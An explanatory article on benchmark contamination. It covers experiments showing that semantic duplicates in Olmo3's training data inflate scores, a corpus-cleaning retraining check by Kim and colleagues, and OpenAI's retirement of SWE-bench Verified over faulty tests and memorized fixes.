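Scoring a model only on the unleaked items assumes that training on the leaked ones didn't help it with the rest. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with Olmo3, a model whose developers have published its training data.

They first measured how much of several benchmarks was in those data. They computed embeddings for all of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the pretraining data, and had a language model judge the closest matches to each benchmark problem. For 77.5% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, at least one of the 100 closest matches was a semantic duplicate. The single closest match was a duplicate for 28.4%. Every problem in MBPP had a duplicate. This is less surprising given that MBPP consists of beginners'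 exercises that many people have written independently, and that the definition of a duplicate included texts containing only part of a problem.

Exact copies of at least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic also remained in the data for the last stage of Olmo3's training, and the model's score on that benchmark rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise, but they didn't train a version without the copies, so other effects of that stage could have contributed.

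Next, they fine-tuned Olmo3 on either exact copies or semantic duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. MuSR, the third benchmark, has murder mysteries for the model to solve. Where they tried several kinds of semantic duplicate, the table shows the kind that led to the highest score on the half used for training.

| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies, trained half | Exact copies, held-out half | Semantic duplicates, trained half | Semantic duplicates, held-out half |
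| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 39.2% | 36.2% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on mysteries it had never seen as on those it had. Someone searching for copies would classify the unseen half of the test as clean, and comparing the two halves would suggest no inflation, even though training on the benchmark had raised both scores by more than 20 points. By contrast, training on semantic duplicates barely improved scores on ZebraLogic, and training on exact copies of MBPP problems helped mainly with those same problems.

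Olmo3 may have improved on the held-out mysteries partly because it learned to reason more like its teacher, and not only because it became familiar with the benchmark. Its training examples included worked solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and it did better on MuSR when the examples came from a better teacher. But its score on a similar benchmark of detective stories barely changed, so whatever it learned didn't generalize far.

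These experiments used much more contamination than an ordinary corpus would contain. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned two models on 10,000 examples, including 500 semantic duplicates of half the MuSR questions, and compared them with models fine-tuned only on clean examples.

| Model | Clean training, all questions | With duplicates, trained half | With duplicates, held-out half |
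| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo3 | 50.0% | 66.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3 | 53.6% | 65.6% | 52.0% |

The models again did much better, by 16 and 12 points, on the questions whose duplicates they had trained on. On the held-out half, one gained about 4 points and the other lost about 2. Each half has only 125 questions, so differences this small could be noise, and Spiesberger and colleagues call the evidence on held-out questions mixed.

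Even this dose may be too high. They estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given problem, and multiplied this by the 125 questions to get 500. This assumes that no training example duplicates more than one problem. If that were true, duplicates of MBPP's 257 problems would make up about 10% of the training data. It seems more likely that one simple program often duplicates several similar exercises.

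In an ordinary benchmark, models are supposed to learn from the training questions and do better on held-out questions of the same kind. The gain becomes a problem when developers present the score as evidence of general reasoning in a model that was never trained for the test.

### Cleaning a corpus and retraining a small model

Researchers with an open corpus can come closer to the original procedure by training a smaller model on it twice, with and without the copies. Kim and colleagues did this to check their finding that models score higher on benchmarks when their training documents use words in similar proportions to the benchmark questions. A model with 1.34 billion parameters scored about 4 points higher when trained on the 20% of a web corpus that best matched seven benchmarks than when trained on a random 20%. They needed the check because documents might match a benchmark's vocabulary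 by containing its questions.

To test this, researchers deleted every document that shared a run of 13 words with any of twelve benchmarks, 0.13% of the 630 million in total. They then selected new training sets from the rest and retrained the models from scratch.

| Training documents | Original corpus | Cleaned corpus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random fifth | 58.26% | 58.77% |
| Best-matching fifth | 62.39% | 62.17% |
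| Difference | 4.13 points | 3.40 points |

Most of the advantage remained, and the 0.7-point change is within the variation between training runs. Verbatim copies therefore can't explain most of the benefit of matching documents. In a similar comparison in *MultiSynt/MT*, removing the flagged documents had no measurable effect on benchmark scores.

Contamination could still be the explanation, although Kim and colleagues conclude that they have ruled it out. Their search for runs of 13 words misses paraphrases, and choosing documents by their vocabulary could favour documents that contain them.

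Their result is also weak evidence about models that have memorized whole test sets. Only 161 of the 36,934 test items had matching text in the corpus. By the limit for a partly leaked test, deleting so few items could lower the average score by at most about 0.2 points, so the experiment couldn't have revealed a large effect of leakage. A small model may also memorize less of its training data than a large one, so the same copies could have more effect on the larger models that companies release.

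### Retiring SWE-bench Verified

Sometimes the most practical response is to abandon the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem in an open-source Python project, and hidden tests check whether the model's fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same.

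One reason was faulty grading. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts each. In about 82 of these (59.4%), they found serious faults in the tests or the description, such as requiring a function name that the description never mentions. If the benchmark's other 418 tasks are sound, a model that solves only those would score 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room for better programming to raise it.

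The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had one model prompt three others about every task, changing its approach over up to 15 turns. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

The two faults make each other worse, because a model can pass some faulty tests by remembering the answer. In one task, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. A good programmer who had never seen the fix would probably fail, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had introduced this parameter.

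OpenAI could have deleted the faulty tasks, as it did in 2024 when it selected these 500 from a larger set. Removing the leaked ones would have been much harder, because each model may have memorized different tasks, and a model may have memorized a fix even if prompting doesn't elicit it. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could reproduce, so nobody can calculate clean scores from its audit. Abandoning the benchmark avoids this work, but it leaves the published scores uncorrected, and new results can't extend the old series.

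OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Its probe found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model produced a complete fix. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis has since replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indices. *K2-Horizon* still uses SWE-bench Verified to compare small models. These models probably score further below the ceiling set by its faulty tests, but they could also have trained on the published fixes.
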